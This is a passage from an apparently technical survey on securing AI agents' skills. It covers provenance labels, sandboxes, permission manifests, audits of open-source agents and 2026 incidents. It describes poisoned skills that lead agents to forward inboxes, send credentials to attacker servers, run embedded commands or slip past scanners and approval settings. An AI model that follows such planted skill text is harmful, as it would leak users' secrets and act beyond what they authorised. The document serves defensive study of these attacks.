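
*AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) tested deletion with a stricter comparison. An agent received and stored a secret code, and the system then summarized the agent's memory. By design, the summary included an exact copy of the code. The researchers deleted the original entry and asked the agent for the code. It answered correctly in about two-thirds of cases, while matched agents that had never received the code never did. Because the code was certain to survive in storage, the test measured whether the model would reveal it after the deletion.

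In another version, no complete copy of the code remained, but separate entries contained its parts and a public rule specified how to join them. Three models reconstructed the code in 62% to 99% of cases. A search for the exact deleted text would have found nothing to remove. When the system instead removed or rebuilt every summary linked to the deleted entry, recovery fell to zero.

This remedy depends on complete links. In *MEMOREPAIR*, Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026) examined stored summaries, tool outputs and skills after their source had been deleted, corrected or replaced. Six existing memory systems left between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected items in use. Their own system follows links from the source to everything made from it, withdraws those items, and returns only rebuilt versions that pass checks. When the links were complete, it left none of the old items in use, as its design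 guarantees.

| Links missing | Affected items still in use |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 0.5% | 8.6% |
| 1% | 17.7% |
| 2% | 34.2% |
| 5% | 61.8% |

A small gap in the links does so much damage because the system follows them in chains. If a page led to a note, and the note led to three skills, losing the link between the page and the note leaves the note and all three skills in use.

Withdrawal can also remove items that the system cannot restore. After deletions in a tool-use benchmark, the system could rebuild and return only 22.4% of the items it considered for repair. In a benchmark of longer tasks, it could do so for only 5.1%, because many items could not be recreated without the deleted source.

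### Labelling before skill formation

These results suggest that a system should mark the quickstart page as untrusted when the agent fetches it. The finished skill has new wording, a new description and sometimes only one part of the original action, so a scanner that examines only the skill must recognise the content in this altered form. An origin label attached when the page is fetched does not depend on that recognition.

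The label also has to identify the particular sources, because "untrusted" is enough to restrict a script but not to work out which scripts to withdraw when one page turns out to be forged. For export_invoices.py, the system should record the page's address and exact version along with the other sources. Ouyang and Hou's signed records can carry this information from one session to the next.

A skill derived from another skill also needs a link to it. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes an attack called EVOMAL, in which an agent imitates a planted skill and stores the result as a new executable skill under another name. If the system records a link when the model reads the planted skill, it would capture a relationship that comparing names or file contents would miss.

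Chen and colleagues raise a related problem, which their one-round experiment did not measure. Once a poisoned skill guides an agent, the agent's new task records may repeat the harmful behaviour, and a later round of skill formation could treat those records as independent support. Each task record should therefore list which skill versions the agent used, so that ten successful runs of one bad script are not counted as ten separate sources.

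If the quickstart page turns out to be forged, these links let the system withdraw export_invoices.py and every skill derived from it. The system must also stop month_end.py, which calls the withdrawn script. The agent can then write a replacement if the company has a reliable description of the billing service from another source; otherwise, the monthly download has to stop.

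## Permissions and sandboxes: what limiting a skill at run time achieves

A forged documentation page may go unnoticed for months, and the script an agent wrote from it will keep running until somebody finds out. Limiting what the script can do at run time reduces the damage in the meantime.

### How the limit works

The *host* is the software that runs the agent and starts its scripts. Before a script starts, the host reads the skill's manifest to find out which capabilities the skill requests. It grants only those that its own policy also allows:

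granted = requested ∩ allowed by the host

While the script runs, the host checks each action against the granted permissions and refuses any action they don't cover. Bhardwaj's confinement theorem for sandboxes describes this kind of check. Unlike the phrase lists in SkillJack's monitoring trial, the check does not depend on how a model worded the skill.

Suppose the manifest of export_invoices.py requests write access to the invoice folder and network access to api.billing.example. The host's policy allows access to that folder and to approved suppliers' servers, so the host grants both requests.

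| Attempted action | Result |
|---|---|
| Connect to api.billing.example | Allowed |
| Follow a redirect to an unknown server | Refused |
| Save 1041.pdf in the invoice folder | Allowed |
| Save ../../contracts/lease.pdf | Refused, because the path leads out of the folder |
| Start another program | Refused |

If the quickstart page had supplied an attacker's address, the manifest would probably request access to that server, but the host's policy would not include it. This protection works only if the company compiled its supplier list without using the page. If the host allowed any server named in a manifest, the page's author could choose which servers the skill can contact. In *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for agents that extend themselves, the host keeps the register of external destinations, so a model cannot make a web address trusted by describing it as trusted in a tool call.

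A manifest also has no effect unless the host enforces it. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards Secure Agent Skills* that Claude Code applies the "allowed-tools" field when it authorises tools, while Anthropic's Agent SDK, a kit for building agents, does not read the field. The same skill can therefore run with different permissions in two Anthropic products.

Where the host makes the check also matters. An operating-system sandbox can block a connection whatever code tries to open it, provided that the limit also covers any programs the script starts. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) monitored agents from inside the Linux kernel. They made their monitor follow child processes and containers, because a monitor attached to one process could miss what its child processes did. A check on the agent's tool calls provides less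 information, since the host receives a request to run export_invoices.py and has to predict what the script will do.

### What the limit does for the invoice script

The limit keeps the user's token from unknown servers, but it does not check whether the script transfers the right data. Without the signature check, a forged invoice can still pass from the permitted server to the permitted folder. If the company also sent its own invoices through the service, a script that uploaded the wrong ones to the permitted server would also stay within the limit. An attacker with an account on the same service might receive stolen files through such uploads. The host could allow only requests that download invoices, which would block uploads but not forged invoices.

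### One sandbox or many

A sandbox can enclose one skill, a whole session, or all skills with the same trust level. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes coding agents like OpenAI's Codex that run each task in its own cloud sandbox, with a separate copy of the files and restricted network access. Claude Code offers several permission modes, from full autonomy to asking the user before every tool call, so the same agent can work at different levels of trust.

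Suppose an agent has 20 skills that each need a different server. If each skill has its own sandbox, export_invoices.py can contact only the server it needs. If all the skills share a sandbox, it can contact all 20 servers and may be able to change files that other skills use. Grouping skills by trust level would separate export_invoices.py from the finance team's payment script, but not from the other untrusted skills. Individual sandboxes restrict each skill more precisely, but somebody has to write 20 policies and arrange how the skills exchange files.

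Pirch and colleagues attacked four open-source agents that protect the machine in different ways. They counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once in three attempts.

| Agent | Sandbox | Attacks on the host system | Attacks across users, skills and memory | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | None by default | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 2 |
| IronClaw | Around individual tools | 1 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 2 |
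| Nanobot | Optional, switched on for the test | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 2 |
| NemoClaw | Around the whole agent | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 2 |

The sandboxes protected the host system well, but NemoClaw's outer sandbox did not protect skills from each other, and a malicious skill could read another skill's private log file. The comparison cannot isolate the effect of sandbox size, because the agents also have different features and two of the attacks in the middle column did not apply to IronClaw. IronClaw also shows that a sandbox must cover every route. It restricts its sandboxed tools to listed web addresses, yet the researchers still got the agent to fetch an arbitrary address.

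### SkillGuard: permissions from a manifest

*SkillGuard* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured what a manifest adds to three coding agents. Each entry in a SkillGuard manifest names a capability, such as reading files or posting to the web, and specifies whether to allow it, refuse it or ask the user. An entry can also set conditions, such as requiring the files to be in the current workspace. When the agent calls a tool, SkillGuard translates the call into a capability and looks it up in the session's list of permissions.

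A shell command can do almost anything, so SkillGuard has a second model read the command and any scripts it mentions, and list the capabilities they need. In one example, a poisoned skill for Word documents tells the agent to run file_backup.py, which sends the document to an attacker. The manifest does not include posting to the web, so SkillGuard blocks the script. This check depends on how the second model reads the code, and the model could miss a network connection that an operating-system sandbox would stop.

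The researchers used 50 skills from a benchmark called SkillInject. Each had a clean version and two poisoned versions, one with a harmful instruction that blended in with the rest and one with an obvious instruction. A judge model decided whether the attack and the user's task had succeeded. The table gives results without SkillGuard, then with it:

| Agent and model | Blended attacks that succeeded | Obvious attacks that succeeded | User's tasks completed |
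|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39 → 27 of 50 | 28 → 18 of 50 | 39 → 39 of 42 |
| Codex CLI, GPT-5.4-mini | 12 → 3 of 50 | 24 → 7 of 50 | 40 → 32 of 41 |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 → 1 of 50 | 3 → 2 of 50 | 29 → 29 of 41 |
| Total | 53 → 31 of 150 | 55 → 27 of 150 | 108 → 100 of 124 |

SkillGuard cut successful blended attacks by about two-fifths and obvious ones by half. The net loss of eight completed tasks was all on Codex, perhaps because the manifests lacked capabilities that the agent needed. The researchers measured task completion with the blended attacks present, so the result does not measure how often SkillGuard would disrupt a clean skill.

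SkillGuard increased token use by about 25% on average. Mean running time rose from 190 to 365 seconds on Codex and from 258 to 343 seconds on Gemini CLI. On Claude Code it fell from 338 to 193 seconds, because that agent tended to stop after a refusal instead of trying another way.

The test approved every request that the manifest declared, so a careful user might have stopped more attacks. But the test also gave the defense an advantage, because two researchers wrote each manifest by hand from the clean version of the skill. A skill that an agent writes from an untrusted page has no clean version, and if the same model also writes the manifest, the manifest may request whatever permissions the poisoned script needs.

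Some attacks succeeded without any extra permission. One poisoned email skill contained instructions to forward every message in the inbox to an outside address, which required the same permissions as sending ordinary email. Another attack replaced politically sensitive words in a document, which required only permission to edit it. Pan and colleagues suggest restricting network permissions to named domains, but that would not stop the forwarding, because the agent would still be using the permitted email service.

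### SkillScope: permissions that depend on the task

*SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes permission depend on what the user asked for. It classes an action as over-privileged if the request does not authorise it or if the agent can complete the task without it. For example, when a user asks for a graph of the past week, one public skill for tracking periods of concentrated work also tells the agent to send the report to somebody on Telegram, a messaging service. Sending the report is over-privileged here, but it would be acceptable if the user had asked to share it.

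SkillScope maps the actions in a skill's instructions and scripts and has a model write user requests that should lead to each suspicious action. It runs the skill in an isolated environment, first with the action and then without it. A judge model decides whether the request authorised the action and whether the skill still completed the task without it. SkillScope then rewrites the skill so that it takes the action only when a request calls for it.

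The researchers labelled 200 skills by hand, half of which contained over-privileged actions. SkillScope identified 95 of those 100 and wrongly flagged 6 of the other 100. Rewriting the 95 skills reduced over-privileged actions, counted separately for each task, by 89%, from 472 to 54. The 472 excludes 35 over-privileged actions that SkillScope missed. If those remained unchanged, the reduction would be 82%.

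The rewritten skills still completed all 249 legitimate tasks, and 236 of the results were equivalent to the originals. Deleting the over-privileged actions instead left only 144 tasks working. Analysis and rewriting used about 47,000 tokens per skill on average and need to be repeated only when the skill changes.

For actions in SKILL.md, the new condition is text that the agent's model has to follow. When SkillScope splits a script into parts, the model still decides which part to run. If the model overlooks a condition, no sandbox stops the action, and Wu and colleagues found cases where long surrounding text caused the model to miss one. On four widely used agents, between 27 and 38 of the original 279 over-privileged actions still occurred. SkillScope's limits are more specific than a manifest's but less reliably enforced than a sandbox's.

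The necessity test could also remove a safeguard. Suppose the invoice script downloaded a supplier's public key to check signatures. With genuine invoices, the script would produce the same files without that download, so SkillScope might classify the download as unnecessary. Replaying the task with a forged invoice would show why the script needs it.

### Why a note is harder to limit

A script runs as a process, and the operating system can identify which process is trying to open a connection. A note has no process of its own, because it affects anything only through the agent. The host can check whether the agent may send email, but it cannot determine which sentence led the agent to send it.

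A separate session with only the script's two capabilities would confine the invoice note as tightly as the script is confined, but the agent couldn't do any other work in that session. If email and payments stay available for other tasks, the note can influence how the agent uses them. SkillGuard has a similar weakness, because each skill the agent loads adds its permissions to the session's list. An instruction in a poisoned document skill could apparently get the agent to use web access that a separate email skill had declared.

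The skill format has an optional setting, "context: fork", for running a skill in a separate context. According to Li and colleagues, the specification does not require hosts to apply it. A separate context would also need its own permissions to confine the skill.

Wu and colleagues scanned 68,312 public skills and found over-privileged actions in 6,590. Instructions caused them in 5,541 skills and code in 1,498, including 449 where both did. A sandbox around scripts would therefore leave most of the over-privileged skills unchanged. These totals do not show that instructions are riskier than code, because most published skills contain no code.

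### Permissions by origin in Java and .NET

In the 1990s, Java's designers tried to base permissions on a program's origin. The first version of Java trusted programs already on the user's machine and put applets, small programs that a web browser downloaded, in a sandbox. Later, a signed applet could have the same access as local code. *JEP 411* (2021), a proposal from OpenJDK, the project that develops Java, describes how Java 1.2 replaced this all-or-nothing choice with specific permissions for specific code. A component called the Security Manager enforced these permissions.

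Before a sensitive operation, the Security Manager checked the permissions of all the running code that had led to it. This stopped a program with few permissions from getting a more powerful one to act for it, but it also made ordinary combinations of programs harder. Under Java's rule, month_end.py could not use export_invoices.py to contact the billing server, because month_end.py has no network permission. Either the user would have to give month_end.py a permission that its own code did not need, or the exporter's author would have to add code to make the Security Manager consider only the exporter's permissions. OpenJDK reports that the easiest solution was often to grant every permission.

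Partial limits were also difficult, because a developer who wanted to restrict only file reading had to list permissions for everything else the program did. The checks were slow, and Java left them off by default for programs started from the command line. Mullan and Buckley's *JEP 486* adds that over 1,000 methods in Java's libraries had to check permissions and over 1,200 had to raise their own permissions. Few applications used the system, and most of those granted themselves every permission. Java 24 permanently disabled the Security Manager, and a future release will remove its programming interface, according to Oracle's *The Security Manager Is Permanently Disabled*.

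Microsoft's .NET Framework had a similar system, code access security, which set a program's permissions according to evidence such as the website it came from and its publisher's signature. The system applied only to .NET code, not to ordinary Windows programs from the same website. Microsoft turned off the machine-wide policy by default in 2010 and left the system out of modern versions of .NET. It now advises developers to rely on boundaries outside the program, such as containers and separate user accounts.

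Sandboxing can still be useful for skills despite this history. Mullan and Buckley recommend containers and operating-system sandboxes as replacements, and these can also confine export_invoices.py. The needs of a script that uses one folder and one server are also much easier to describe than those of a large Java application. Describing them could become difficult again in a library of hundreds of skills that call each other, especially if users respond to broken tasks by granting every permission. Java and .NET also used a program's origin to decide how much it should be allowed to do. A two-part label can instead limit a skill's authority according to its job and use its origin for decisions about its results.

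Mullan and Buckley also observe that most current threats involve malicious data, against which the Security Manager offered little protection. A forged invoice in a permitted folder is a threat of this kind.

### Does a tight sandbox make the origin label unnecessary?

If a sandbox works regardless of who wrote the code, recording the code's origin is nearly pointless for some skills. For example, a script that turns public figures into a chart can do little damage if it has no network access and can write only to an empty folder, and the user can check the chart against the figures.

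Most skills produce results that an agent or another program then uses. Suppose the agent copied a line of sample code from the quickstart page into export_invoices.py, and that line prints "The supplier's bank details have changed; update the payment record". Printing a sentence breaks no sandbox rule, but the agent then reads the sentence and may have access to the payment records even though the script does not.

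Pirch and colleagues found that all four of their agents put trusted and untrusted material into one shared context. An attack that used untrusted content to add commands to a tool call worked on three of them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* compares access control to a gate that only controls whether an agent may use a resource. It recommends adding information-flow labels to track where data goes afterwards.

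Girrens and Wang give a rule for labelling a tool's result. If λ_in is the combined label of the tool's inputs and of the context in which the agent called it, and λ_out is the label assigned to that tool's output, then:

label(result) = λ_in ⊔ λ_out

For export_invoices.py, λ_out has to include the quickstart page, as in Garby and colleagues' rule for generated code. The user, the quickstart page and the billing server could therefore all have influenced the result. A system that had discarded the script's origin label could not determine this, so a sandbox cannot replace the label for any skill whose results matter.

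*Agent libOS* combines labels in the same cautious way for tool results, including those of "JIT" (just-in-time) tools. *APPA* (2026) adds each tool's output label to the label of the whole run, and checks a call against the label the run would have afterwards. This matters if one script reads a confidential file and sends it out in the same call. The run has read nothing confidential before the call, so a check against the earlier label would let the script send the file.

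These labels restrict what the agent can do next. Under a rule like the one in FIDES, which *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* also describes, the agent could not make consequential calls after reading the exporter's output. To avoid this, the host could discard the printed text and report only how many files the script saved, so the page could influence only that number. Zhou and colleagues instead keep the result out of the main agent's context, much as FIDES does with variables, but let the sub-agent that handles the result use tools.

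The saved PDFs also need the label, because pay_invoices.py will read them. *When Safe Skills Collide* (2026) suggests attaching to each value a set of permitted uses that can only shrink as the value passes from one tool to the next. An invoice that an untrusted script saved could then go to a person for approval, but not straight to the bank.

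## Audits and field observations: how deployed agents treat skills

Agents in use today have few of these protections. In *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) audited 11 open-source agents in September 2026, including OpenClaw, Hermes Agent and Qwen Code. None runs in a sandbox by default, although one, DB-GPT, isolates the code it executes. None tracks whether the details of a tool call came from a skill or the user.

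### How skill text reaches a command

The program TrustProbe searches an agent's source code for routes from the text of a skill to a sensitive operation, such as starting a program or writing a file. It applies taint analysis to the agent instead of the script. It found 1,566 candidate routes.

Many candidate routes never carry anything harmful, so TrustProbe tests them. A model writes a plausible skill for each route, and TrustProbe adds a unique marker string. It installs the skill, has the agent use it, and records the operations that follow. It confirms a route only if the agent reaches the sensitive operation by that route and the marker appears in the operation's arguments. The researchers then look for a visible effect, such as a file created by a harmless test command. If a skill fails, a model revises it, for up to eight rounds or 15 minutes per sensitive function.

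In one test, the user asked OpenClaw only to use the skill and follow its instructions. The skill listed a command among its inputs, and OpenClaw ran the command exactly as written.

The tests reached 1,150 of the routes and confirmed 104, all with a visible harmful effect. Of these, 49 let the skill run commands, 27 disclosed files and 22 changed files. The other six made network requests or ran injected code. Every agent had at least one confirmed route, and OpenClaw had the most, with 24.

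A skill exists to tell an agent what to do, and users often want the agent to run commands from it. Wang and colleagues count a route as a vulnerability when no check has validated the text for that operation, the user has not agreed to this kind of use, and the agent has lost track of where the text came from. Even an accurate trust label would not affect these 104 routes, because the agent does not consult one before it acts.

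The count also depends on the test conditions. The agents all ran on one model, DeepSeek-v4-flash, with their most permissive settings. A more cautious model might have refused some of the commands. A longer search might have found more routes, since the first versions of the skills exposed 75 and the revised versions another 29.

### The same text as a skill and as a message

The researchers then removed the header from each successful skill and pasted the rest into an ordinary user message. Only 33 of the 104 attacks worked again. The rate was 1 in 24 for OpenClaw and 1 in 12 for Kimi Code CLI, but 9 in 13 for Pochi.

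The agents' source code partly explains why they give more weight to text installed as a skill than to the same text in a user's message, even though a user's own message should count for more than a stranger's file. OpenClaw lists the installed skills under the heading "Skills (mandatory)" in its standing instructions and tells the model to read and follow any that match the task. Kimi Code CLI puts the skill's text in a special block and opens the turn with an instruction to follow it. In Pochi, ordinary messages can reach many of the same operations, so installing the text as a skill makes less difference.

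The drop from 104 to 33 probably exaggerates the effect. The researchers chose the 104 because each had already worked once, but some would have failed on a repeat run even as installed skills. Their experiment with approval settings, described below, gives a rough idea of this variation: of 49 repeat runs with no evidence that a control had blocked the attack, 18 failed. A pasted message also counted only if it used the original route, so the tally would miss the same harm by another route.

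When an agent writes a skill from a documentation page, the skill should keep the page's trust label. In several of these agents, however, the page's text has more influence as a skill than the same words would have in a message.

### Real skills with one address changed

TrustProbe's test skills were artificial, so Wang and colleagues also installed 633 real ones from public registries and official collections. In 743 of 2,963 tests (25.1%), an agent used text from the skill, such as a web address or a command, in one of the operations that TrustProbe had found unprotected.

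A skill can count toward this quarter without being malicious or even faulty. For example, a legitimate skill for downloading invoices would count if the agent used the billing server's address from it without checking that address.

To find out what an attacker could do with such skills, the researchers altered copies of 15 of them. They mostly replaced the address of a service or installer with one for a server they controlled, and in ten cases they changed at most two lines. One altered skill led OpenClaw to send a complete pair of login credentials to the researchers' server. Another routed all 20 of a bot's login requests through it.

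The false server address in export_invoices.py is the same kind of change. These cases show that an agent can act on such a change without noticing anything wrong. They can't be used to estimate a success rate, because the researchers picked skills that contained suitable addresses and reported only the alterations they completed.

### What approval settings stopped

Eight of the 11 agents have settings that require approval for certain actions. The researchers repeated the 89 attacks on those agents with the strictest settings that worked without a person present. Under these settings, requests for approval failed automatically.

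| Agent | Attacks with permissive settings | Attacks that still worked | Why they still worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 24 | 22 | The rules do not cover its file tools (19), and its default way of running commands skips the check (3) |
| Kimi Code CLI | 12 | 6 | It accepts the user's rules but never loads them |
| Hermes Agent | 16 | 1 | Its file search starts a shell that the rule does not cover |
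| Qwen Code | 8 | 1 | An internal program runs outside the check |
| Pi Coding Agent | 3 | 1 | The rule does not cover reading files |
| OpenCode, Cline and Mistral Vibe | 26 | 0 | |
| Total | 89 | 31 | |

OpenClaw accounts for most of the failures. Across the other seven agents, 9 of 65 attacks (14%) worked. Approval settings can therefore work well when they cover the operation and the agent checks them. The test assumed that nobody would approve a harmful request, but real users sometimes do.

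Attacks that disclosed files were the hardest to stop, and 14 of 20 still worked. Several agents treat reading a file as harmless because it changes nothing, although the file may contain a password.

The failure in Kimi Code CLI would be hard for users to notice, because the agent could accept their rule against running commands and still leave them unprotected.

### Origin as a reason to grant permission

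Wang and colleagues searched the code of all 11 agents for any use of a skill's origin. They concluded that agents that consult it do so to grant permission, not to refuse it, and gave three examples:

| Agent | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Qwen Code | Approves in advance the tools listed in the skill's "allowed-tools" field |
| OpenClaw | Has a setting that automatically trusts programs bundled with an installed skill |
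| Pochi | Classes loading a skill as a read-only action, so it needs no approval |

The first case is the most worrying for skills written from documentation. The skill's author fills in "allowed-tools" and so chooses which tools need no approval. If a model writes the header after reading an untrusted page, the page may have influenced that choice. Claude Code also uses this field, so the same applies there.

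Pochi is weaker evidence because it treats every skill as safe to load, rather than trusting some skills more because of their origin. Kimi Code CLI comes closer to keeping a useful record. It records that a skill started the current turn, but does not attach that record to the skill's text when the text is used in later tool calls.

### Hermes Agent's rules for outside skills

Hermes Agent is a partial exception to the researchers' conclusion, because it restricts some skills based on their source. Nous Research lists four trust levels. "Builtin" skills come with the program, and "official" ones are optional extras from the same developers. "Trusted" skills come from selected collections, such as those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Hugging Face and Nvidia. All others are "community" skills, including any that a user installs from a web address.

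Hermes scans skills from outside sources before installing them. If the scan raises concerns about a community skill, Hermes blocks it, but the user can override the block with `--force` unless the verdict is "dangerous".

A downloaded software project can also contain skills, which Hermes ignores until the user declares the project trusted. It then scans each skill, leaves out any that it rates dangerous, and repeats the scan whenever a skill's content changes. The repeated scan matters because the user trusts the project as a whole, and later updates may change its files.

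Skills that the agent writes for itself have no place in the list of four levels. Suppose the billing company's website offers a ready-made invoice skill and also a quickstart page with the same instructions. The default treatment depends on the route:

| Route into Hermes Agent | Default check | Record of the source |
|---|---|---|
| The user installs the skill from its web address | Scan, under the community rules | Web address, content hash and scan findings |
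| The user downloads a project that contains the skill | The user must trust the project, then scan | Location in the project, with a "project" tag |
| The agent writes the skill from the quickstart page with /learn | None | None described |

The third route gets the least scrutiny, although it is the only one where a model rewords the material and may introduce mistakes.

Hermes has a scanner for the agent's own skills, but it is off by default. Nous Research says the scanner flagged too much legitimate work, such as skills that use the SSH key folder or mention an API key. Yang and colleagues found the same weakness in other scanners. A setting that requires approval for every skill the agent writes is also off by default. When a user turns it on, Hermes holds each new or changed skill so the user can compare the versions and accept the change.

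### "Agent-created" as a trust level

An earlier description of Hermes includes a fifth level. MolTrust's *Hermes Agent's skill trust model is a four-repo allowlist* (2026), from June, reproduces the rules from the source code. A skill rated "safe" passed at every level, so the level mattered only for the other two verdicts:

| Trust level | Skill rated "caution" | Skill rated "dangerous" |
|---|---|---|
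| Built-in | Accepted | Accepted |
| Trusted | Accepted | Refused |
| Community | Refused | Refused |
| Agent-created | Accepted | The user decides |

Under these rules, a "caution" verdict would block a stranger's skill but allow one the agent wrote from the stranger's web page. MolTrust, which builds an identity system for agents, acknowledges its interest in the subject, but the table is specific enough for anyone to check against the June code.

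Nous Research's current documentation supports only part of this account. It lists no "agent-created" level, and its only rule for the optional scanner is that any flagged change triggers a request for approval. That rule is stricter than the one in the June table if "flagged" includes "caution" verdicts, and the same if it means only "dangerous" ones.

The default setting matters more than this difference because, when the scanner is off, an agent-written skill receives no verdict and neither version of the rule applies. MolTrust made the same point in June.

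Even with the scanner on, the "agent-created" category would be a poor origin label because it identifies the writer of a file but not what the writer had read. It would cover both a skill based on the user's own notes and a skill based on a forged quickstart page. Denning's rule would label the first with the user and the second with both the user and the page.

Nous Research's documentation describes much better records for skills that users install from outside than for skills made with /learn. For an installed skill, Hermes stores the web address, a hash of the exact content, the scanner's version and findings, and the time. A command can later check whether the original has changed. The documentation describes no such record for a /learn skill, so there is nothing to compare with the quickstart page if it changes or turns out to be forged.

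The agent could write the page's address into the skill itself, but a later edit might remove it. Some of Hermes's rules for writing skills keep them short and reusable but remove clues that could connect a bad step to the page it came from. When Hermes condenses a large source, it must not reproduce passages from it, and skills should leave out dates, quoted conversations and the story behind a rule. Anything2Skill, by contrast, keeps an excerpt of the source with each skill.

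When agents share skills, even the record of who wrote them can be lost. Users can tell Hermes to save new skills in a folder that several agents use, and Hermes treats skills in such folders much like local ones. Another agent could then load the invoice skill with no sign that a model had written it.

### Commands and secrets in Hermes skills

Hermes has one rule that uses a skill's origin the way a trust label should. According to Nous Research's *Creating Skills*, a SKILL.md file can contain short shell commands that run before the model reads the text, for example to insert today's date. This feature is off by default because the commands run on the user's machine without approval. Even if a user turns it on, Hermes refuses to run such commands from community skills.

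The refusal holds even if the user installed the skill with "--force" despite a warning. If Hermes cannot read the file that records where the skills in a folder came from, it runs none of their commands.

The commands run in built-in skills, trusted skills and what Nous Research calls "your own skills". Nous Research does not specify whether "your own skills" include those the agent wrote. If they do, and the feature is on, a command that the agent copied from the quickstart page into a skill could run every time that skill loads.

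Hermes normally withholds API keys and other secrets from the code it runs. According to Nous Research's *Security*, it automatically makes an exception when a skill's header names a secret that the user has stored. Loading the skill then makes that secret available to the agent's scripts and commands, even inside a container. The exception doesn't cover Hermes's own credentials, such as the keys for its language models.

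The invoice script needs the billing token, so the exception is useful. But the header determines which secrets the script receives, and in a skill made with /learn, an untrusted page may have influenced the header. The page could lead the agent to list a second service's key as well.

Running Hermes in a container protects the user's other files but does not by itself protect the token. Nous Research warns that code in a container can read the secrets passed to it and send them out. Hermes also skips its checks for dangerous commands when it runs in a container, because the container is meant to be the security boundary. Stopping a script from sending the token to an attacker's server would therefore also require a network restriction.

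### Flaws and malice in public registries

Surveys of public skills give very different figures because they count different things. Trent (2026), in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector*, summarises two of them, one by the security company Snyk and a later one of nearly 100,000 skills. The table sets them beside two scans described earlier, by the developers of SkillScope and MalSkills:

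| What the researchers counted | Share of skills |
|---|---|
| Any security flaw (Snyk) | More than a third |
| At least one critical issue (Snyk) | 13.4% |
| Actions that the user's task did not need or authorise (SkillScope) | 9.6%, or 6,590 of 68,312 |
| Confirmed malicious skills (MalSkills) | 0.27%, or 400 of 150,108 |
| Confirmed malicious skills (later survey) | About 0.16%, or 157 of nearly 100,000 |

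Snyk's critical issues include both malware and secrets that authors left in skills by accident, so the 13.4% is not an estimate of how many authors are malicious. The two lowest figures count only confirmed cases and exclude any malicious skills the researchers missed, so they are closer to minimum estimates.

A few attackers can also change the malicious share quickly. Trent reports that one attacker was responsible for more than half of the 157 confirmed malicious skills. The share therefore depends on how many copies that attacker uploaded and how soon the registry removed them, and it is a poor measure of the risk from an ordinary author. It also counts every skill once, regardless of how many people installed it.

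The choice of figure affects how users should read a scanner's warning. If 0.16% of skills were malicious, rather than the 1% assumed in the earlier example, only about 2% of the skill-vetter scanner's warnings would be for malicious skills, down from 13%. Many of the other warnings might still point to a real flaw, but a warning would be weak evidence that the skill's author was hostile.

VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) draws on 35,878 skills submitted to the service. Such a collection can reveal methods of attack, but it is not a random sample of the skills people use, so a larger one does not necessarily give better estimates.

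### Two labels that failed in 2026

In June 2026, the security firm AIR tested whether a skill could change its behaviour after passing a scan. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AIR published a fake skill in a popular marketplace and promoted it with an Instagram advertisement. The skill contained no malicious code, but it sent agents to an outside web page that AIR could rewrite at any time. Every scanner AIR tried, including those from Cisco and Nvidia, rated the skill safe.

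AIR then changed what the link delivered. The new content was harmless by design and collected only the user's email address. AIR, which offers a competing scanner, says the skill reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on company accounts.

The "safe" verdicts may have been accurate for the files the scanners examined, but the agents also followed text outside those files. An invoice skill could have the same weakness if its SKILL.md included an instruction to check the quickstart page before every export. The page might be genuine when somebody reviews the skill but forged a month later. Keeping a copy of the page inside the skill would prevent this, although the copy could go out of date.

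In September, AIR disclosed a failure involving plugins, which are packages that add features to an agent. A marketplace can "pin" a plugin to one reviewed version, identified by a hash. Constantin (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, reports that the owner of a plugin's repository could replace a pinned plugin with malicious code in the coding agents Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI.

The agents read the pin but did not check that the installed code matched it. They could therefore report a correctly pinned installation while running different code. According to Trent, Claude Code and Codex also updated plugins automatically, so an attacker could replace an installed plugin without any action by the user.

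The missing check was in the agent, so AIR's *Plugin4Shell* advises users to update the agent. Marketplaces could not solve the problem by reviewing plugins more carefully. Trent writes that Anthropic and OpenAI had fixed their agents, while Microsoft had released no fix for Copilot by the time of the disclosure. Google retired Gemini CLI instead of repairing it.

The pin in this case was correct but had no effect, as could also happen with a rule in Kimi Code CLI. A label protects the user only if the agent compares it with the code it is about to run.

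### Skills that never reach a registry

A script like export_invoices.py would probably not appear in any of these surveys, because the agent saves it on the user's machine, where it isn't scanned by registries or counted by researchers. Public data therefore cannot show how many such skills exist, how many contain code, or how many came from untrusted pages.

Published skills are a poor substitute for private ones, because their authors usually write them for strangers. A private skill may contain one company's server addresses and folder names and run every month with that company's passwords. The most likely fault may also differ, since registries attract people who want to spread malware, while a private skill is more likely to repeat an omission from a carelessly written page. No survey has compared the two groups.

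TrustProbe shows what an agent could do with a bad private skill, but not how often documentation produces one. A model wrote the audit's artificial skills specifically to reach sensitive operations, and the real skills came from public collections.

The lack of known incidents is weak evidence that private skills are safe. If export_invoices.py omitted the signature check, it would run normally until somebody altered an invoice. The company might then notice a payment to the wrong account, but it would have little reason to suspect a web page that its agent had read a year earlier.

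Researchers could ask volunteers to share their private skill libraries. They would also need a record of which pages the agent had read and what those pages contained at the time. Without that record, they could find that a skill made with /learn lacks a signature check, but could not tell whether the check was missing from the page or the model had omitted it.

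## Testing and reuse: when a skill's label may change

After a year of monthly downloads, export_invoices.py has run twelve times without a reported problem. Whether the user should now trust it more depends on what the user wants to conclude:

| Claim | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| The script works | Runs on realistic tasks, with somebody checking the results |
| The script stays within its permissions | A full record of the files it changed and the servers it contacted, or a sandbox that blocks everything else |
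| The quickstart page was honest | A comparison with an independent source, such as the company's contract |

Successful runs are evidence that the script works. They are almost no evidence about the page, because a careful forger would also want the script to work. Bayes' rule gives their effect on the odds that the page was honest:

odds after = odds before × P(success | honest page) / P(success | forged page)

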